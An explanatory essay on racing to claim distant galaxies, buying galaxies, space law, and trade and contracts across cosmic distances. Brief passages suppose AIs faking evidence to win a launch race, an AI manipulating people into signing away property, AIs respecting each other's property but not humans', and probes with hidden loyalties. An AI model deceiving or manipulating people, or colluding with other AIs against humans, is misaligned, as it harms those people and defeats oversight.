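In an online discussion of futures with several powerful actors, one participant noted that slightly faster probes, launched a few years later, could overtake probes launched in a hurry. A commenter replied that designing probes almost as fast as light would probably take less time than working out what to do with the universe. An actor in a race would have to launch as soon as it had probes that fast, with goals it might have rejected after more thought. It would also put most of its computing power into winning, leaving little for thinking about those goals.

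However, an actor that rushed to launch probes could leave some decisions for later. It could claim a galaxy first and decide how to use it afterwards, because radio instructions sent long after launch could arrive at the same time as the probes. This would work only if the probes waited for the instructions and followed them. If the probes travelled to Andromeda at 99% of light speed, the actor would have about 25,000 years after launch to decide. It would still have to settle before launch whose instructions the probes should follow, and a later government or a thief might gain control of the transmitter.

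A leader might instead give up some galaxies in exchange for time to think. The commenter suggested that if only a very narrow range of uses had much value, one probe with carefully chosen goals could be worth more than a trillion probes with rushed goals. How much the leader would have to give up depends on the kind of race.

| Kind of race | Cost to the leader of waiting until it is second |
|---|---|
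| Equal speeds, no losses, first to land keeps the whole galaxy | Everything |
| The same, but with 40 probes per galaxy and independent losses | Its share falls from 91% to 7% |
| 500-tonne payloads, Sun's output split equally, one-year lead | Almost nothing |

In the middle row, if reflection were certain to find the best use for the galaxies, the leader should wait only if its rushed plan would achieve less than about 8% of what the best plan could. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* puts the chance of humanity answering the hardest questions, such as what consciousness is, at 10–30%. If reflection succeeded 20% of the time and otherwise changed nothing, that threshold would fall below 2%. Both thresholds assume that the leader sees no value in whatever its rival does with the galaxies.

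If both sides agreed to wait, they would get the time and lose much less. Ord recommends a "long reflection" before humanity spreads to the stars, and reflecting for a million years would mean losing only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies.

The commenter also suggested that very advanced AIs might avoid a race without signing an agreement. If two AIs reason in nearly the same way, each can expect the other to reach the same decision, so each would be choosing between both waiting and both launching. Functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also be running, recommends this reasoning.

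The AIs would have to be very similar for this to work. Return to the two equal rivals with square-root utility, for whom waiting together scores 0.71, racing scores 0.5, launching alone scores 1 and being left behind scores 0. If c is the chance that the other AI makes the same choice, waiting is better when

0.71c > 0.5c + (1 − c),

which requires c to be above about 83%. With utility x and a race that has a 10% chance of destroying everything, c has to be above 95%. If the race destroys nothing, an AI with utility x does at least as well by launching however similar its rival is. Rival developers might well build AIs that think alike, but each AI would need good evidence of this before it risked every galaxy on it, and an AI that planned to launch would have every reason to fake that evidence.

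## Could money, legal claims or later trade change the shares?

Someone who can't launch a probe might still hope to buy galaxies from someone who can. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has reportedly talked about doing this for years. The Currency's *The connections that turned a precocious teen into the fallen Nostradamus* describes him explaining the idea at San Francisco dinner parties. *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he planned to save money for the purchase. The idea had mostly circulated on specialist forums, but by August 2026 it had reached a national newspaper.

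An auction of galaxies would turn shares of Earth's wealth into shares of the reachable universe, which is why MacAskill expects it to favour the richest. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, and Ord counts 20 billion reachable galaxies. If the owners of that capital bid all of it, the average galaxy would cost about $20,000, and a person with $1 billion could buy about 50,000 of them.

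The buyer would also have to keep up with growth. If the world's capital doubled ten times before the auction and the buyer still had $1 billion, that money would buy only 49 galaxies. One way to keep up might be to own part of a leading AI company. According to *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Aschenbrenner and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel believe people will be able to trade AI shares for galaxies. But investing in AI doesn't guarantee that savings will keep up. Landymore reports that Aschenbrenner's fund lost more than two thirds of its value in July 2026.

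### Who would sell?

In an online discussion of Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Kokotajlo argued that whoever builds the spacecraft will by default decide who gets rights over distant galaxies. He gave the example of a Germany that had grown rich by taxing robot factories on its soil. Germany could try to build its own probes, but it would lack the technology, so it would have to hope that the leader chose to give it some galaxies, perhaps in return for money, labour or raw materials.

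Davidson replied that money can buy AI and advanced machinery, so rich outsiders could become able to settle the stars. Kokotajlo answered that the leader would want the stars for itself, so it would keep its best AI, sell its second best, and refuse any customer it suspected of planning to go there.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree mainly about how long the leader's monopoly would last. Kokotajlo assumes that only one actor has superintelligence and that everyone else's products are much worse. Davidson expects a second supplier within months, before the leader has outgrown everyone else. Kokotajlo doesn't think leaks would end the monopoly in time, because spying and gossip happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, a design that took a year to leak would be a century out of date. A follower with good AI of its own might copy designs in less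 than a year.

Competition would also lower the price. Suppose a buyer wants enough launches to take 1% of all the stars. A monopolist that sold those launches would lose the whole 1%. If ten equal rivals were going to divide the stars and the buyer's probes took equally from each, the rival that sold the launches would lose only 0.1% of all the stars and keep the entire payment. Each rival would be tempted to sell before another did.

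The launches would cost almost nothing. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, sending 40 antimatter probes to a galaxy takes roughly as much energy as humanity now uses in two years, which a Dyson swarm capturing 0.1% of the Sun's light would collect in two milliseconds. The price of a galaxy would therefore depend on how much the seller wanted to keep it.

Many possible leaders in AGI might not value distant galaxies much. Reaching Andromeda takes at least 2.5 million years. If an actor values a benefit 0.01% less for each year of delay, a benefit that arrives after that wait is worth about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ of what it would be worth today. A company whose shareholders discounted the future at even that rate should be willing to sell its claims to Andromeda and every galaxy beyond it for a small gain today.

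This is probably the best case for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a patient buyer could trade with an impatient leader even if the leader had a monopoly. But the buyer would need to own something the leader wanted, and once the leader produced more than everyone else combined, it might want only land and other things it couldn't manufacture.

A careful buyer would ask for its own probes, with instructions it had checked, because it would take millions of years to find out whether the seller had kept a promise of a galaxy. The seller would also have to leave that galaxy off its own list of targets.

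### Would anyone honour a share certificate?

*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property always depends on power. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, and the Spanish took it. A chief executive with an AI loyal only to him wouldn't step down just because the board had a legal right to remove him. Even an AI that respected contracts could persuade people to sign away everything they owned. Several AIs might respect each other's property, as countries often respect borders, but not respect property owned by humans.

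One commenter on the post argued that money could keep its value. In the commenter's view, if AI companies get their systems to follow written rules, those rules will probably still require the AI to obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. Anyone who wanted to change the rules secretly would need help from many people, some of whom would object. Rich people and policymakers also have an interest in preserving the existing order, and there may be no time to replace it. Another commenter objected that most shareholders have no direct influence over an AI's values, so their property would depend on the executives and officials who do.

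The defence works better for a house or a bank account than for a galaxy. Existing law already determines who owns the house, so an AI that obeyed the law would have a definite claim to protect.

Some kinds of property don't need a legal system. One commenter pointed to the biologist John Maynard Smith's explanation of why animals respect each other's territory. Suppose two animals want a prize worth V, and losing a fight costs C. Each follows the rule "fight if you got there first, otherwise leave". If each is first half the time, its average gain is V/2. An animal that always fights would gain V when it was first and (V − C)/2 on average when it was second, for an overall average of

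(3V − C)/4.

This is less than V/2 whenever C is greater than V. If fighting does more damage than the prize is worth, it is better to respect the first arrival, even if nobody enforces the rule.

The same reasoning could protect a probe that had already landed. It would do little for someone holding a certificate on Earth unless all the rivals had already agreed that certificates decided ownership. The reasoning also fails if one side is so strong that it would lose very little by fighting.

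Another commenter claimed a galaxy exactly 2,204,545,130 light years away and asked why people shouldn't establish property rights over the whole universe now, since it would cost almost nothing. But anyone else could claim the same galaxy just as easily, so the claim gives a rival no reason to stay away.

### What does space law allow?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, forbids countries to appropriate outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. On the usual reading, governments can't own galaxies, so they can't sell them or grant them to companies.

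Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can own material extracted from bodies in space. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell what they mine from asteroids and other bodies, but disclaims US sovereignty over the bodies themselves. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, state that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. Critics answer that the Outer Space Treaty forbids appropriation by use, and that mining uses up a body that nobody is allowed to own. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for an international system to manage such resources, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

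Under the American reading of the treaty, a leader might take a star system without claiming it. The treaty lets owners keep their spacecraft wherever the spacecraft go, and the leader would also own whatever its spacecraft mined. If the leader turned every planet and asteroid into solar collectors, other countries would be free to visit the system but would have nothing left to use.

None of these documents names anyone to enforce the rules beyond Earth. The treaty requires countries to consult each other about harmful interference, but it has no court or police of its own. A country can also leave the treaty a year after giving notice. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them.

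*The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the treaty's enforcement is weak and depends on everyone's goodwill. It calls for the law to recognise space as an environment, and points to agreements under which countries already look after shared environments peacefully. This might help protect the Moon or the orbits around Earth, because other countries could punish an offender at home, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to remove settlers from another galaxy.

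Law could still affect the shares before launch, while the leader has employees, factories and bank accounts that a court can reach. For example, a government could grant a launch licence only if the leader agreed to carry other people's probes. Once the probes had left, a court could only punish the people who sent them.

### Does it matter who owns the galaxies first?

If owners can trade, their initial shares might not last. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry too much about who gets space resources first. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, and an owner who holds out for a better price encourages others to invent substitutes. Governments can also break up companies that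 become too powerful.

Goldstein and Salib are therefore less enthusiastic about the alternatives to "finders keepers" that MacAskill and Moorhouse mention, such as common ownership or an equal share for every person. An equal division would give everyone alive about two and a half galaxies. Anyone who wanted to use a large region would have to bargain with millions of owners, and a few could hold out for a very high price. Goldstein and Salib think clear, medium-sized holdings usually work best, even if people get them by arriving first.

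The historical examples depend on conditions that a leader in space might not face. Standard Oil's competitors could find oil it didn't own, and the American government was strong enough to break it up. If one actor held every reachable galaxy, its competitors would have no other galaxies to claim, and no government could force it to sell.

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill accepts that owners might trade star systems or give them away, but he expects the final allocation to depend heavily on the first. To see why, suppose there are 100 equal regions, each with one unit of habitable planets and one unit of gas for fuel. The leader gets 3 points from each unit of planets and 1 from each unit of gas. The follower gets 1 from planets and 3 from gas. Either would have 400 points if it owned everything.

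If the leader takes 90 regions, it starts with 360 points and the follower starts with 40. Both gain if the follower trades its planets for the leader's gas. If they trade one unit of planets for one unit of gas, the leader rises to 380 points and the follower to 60. The leader can refuse any trade that would leave it with fewer than 360 points, so the follower can reach at most 120.

| Starting share of the regions | Points without trade | Points after trade, depending on the terms |
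|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 40 to 120 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 to 333 |
| 90% | 360 | 360 to 387 |

An owner that starts with a tenth of the regions can triple its points by trading and still have fewer than an owner that starts with half and never trades. Gifts could change the result much more, but the leader would decide who received them.

Trade can change the number of galaxies each side owns far more than it changes their points. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical group that wants a pleasant life in the Milky Way and another that wants as much wellbeing as possible anywhere. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies, both get almost everything they want. A leader with the first group's goals could own every galaxy and willingly trade nearly all of them for a follower's property in the Milky Way. The follower would then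 own most of the universe, provided it had kept something in the Milky Way that the leader wanted.

Owners might also trade because their attitudes to risk differ. It may be impossible to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a cautious owner could sell its claim to a buyer more willing to take the chance.

### What if both sides want everything?

MacAskill and Moorhouse see much less room for trade when both sides value each extra galaxy as much as the last and don't mind waiting. If the two sides want to use the galaxies for different things, one side's gain is usually the other's loss. The actors most likely to race for distant galaxies have these preferences, so they are also the least likely to trade the galaxies afterwards.

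Goldstein and Salib reply that even these actors can gain from specialisation and invention. One civilisation could study propulsion while the other learned to turn matter into computers more efficiently, and they could then exchange what they had learned. Goldstein and Salib point out that saving time would let them reach more galaxies, since some pass out of reach every year. Saving a year would gain only one part in 5 billion, but faster probes could gain much more. Increasing the speed of coasting probes from 50% to 80% of light speed would put more than six times as many galaxies within reach. The two sides would have to exchange that knowledge before they launched.

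Better ways to use matter would stay valuable after launch. Suppose a follower with no galaxies discovers how to make every star 10% more useful. The leader would gain by paying anything less than about 9% of its stars for the discovery, so the follower could end up with more than a billion galaxies. The follower would have to sell before the leader's own AI made the same discovery. MacAskill thinks useful inventions might eventually run out, which would end this way of earning a share, but Goldstein and Salib think they may never run out.

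Owners can also gain by pooling resources for something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes people who most want simulations of themselves but also care a thousandth as much about a good that everyone values. If they pool their resources, each gets a million times as much of the shared good as they could alone, which makes them a thousand times better off.

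Pooling resources for a shared good is much less attractive when one owner has nearly everything. If a million equal owners pool everything, each gains if it values the shared good more than a millionth as much as its private one. A leader that owned 99% of the resources would gain only if it valued the shared good more than 99% as much as its private one.

Threats could move resources without benefiting both sides. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat a great many animals. A follower with a small territory might extort a power with a larger one in this way. The follower would need to make its threat believable, and a much stronger leader might attack it instead of handing over resources.

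### Contracts that outlast civilisations

A message between the Milky Way and Andromeda takes 2.5 million years. An owner that paid in advance and got nothing back would wait at least that long to find out, and its response would take another 2.5 million years to arrive.

Traders often keep their promises because they want to do business again. Over five million years, that incentive could be very weak. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that either side collapses or changes its goals, the chance that both last long enough is

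e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%.

If the owners were 4 light years apart, it would take eight years to discover a broken promise and respond. At the same risk, there would be a 99.999% chance that both were still there by then.

The expansion of space prevents many deals. If settlement spread at nearly the speed of light, most settlers could never get a message home, as Olson's limit shows. They could still trade with their neighbours for billions of years, but eventually only galaxies held together by gravity could exchange anything.

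Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break. Between distant galaxies, the safest contract would need no further messages. For example, two owners could each agree before launch to use 1% of their territory as the other wished, and build the promise into all their probes. They would have to inspect each other's probes, which could have hidden loyalties, just as an AGI enforcing a treaty could.

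Physical goods would rarely be worth sending between galaxies. Accelerating cargo to 99% of light speed takes about six times the energy that converting its entire mass into energy would release, so the receiver could make almost anything at home with less energy. At 10% of light speed, the energy needed falls from about six times that amount to about 0.5% of it, but a shipment from Andromeda would take 25 million years.

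Goldstein and Salib cite a 1978 paper on interstellar trade by the economist Paul Krugman, who argued that traders should calculate interest on cargo by the time that passes on the planets, even though less time passes on a fast ship. At 1% interest a year, goods that took nine years to arrive from Alpha Centauri would have to sell for about 9% more than they cost. At the same rate, no price could cover the interest on a journey of 2.5 million years.

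Designs, scientific discoveries and works of art would be much easier to exchange, because they can travel as radio signals or light. But a seller can't take back a design after sending it, and a buyer that pays first may receive nothing useful. Distant owners might instead give each other information, especially if sharing it took few resources and they no longer feared attack.

Most trade in stars would probably happen between neighbours. If the leader and the follower both had several landing points in a galaxy, settlers on either side of a boundary could negotiate within a few years and hand over stars soon afterwards. But if the leader had taken the whole galaxy, the nearest other owner might be millions of light years away.
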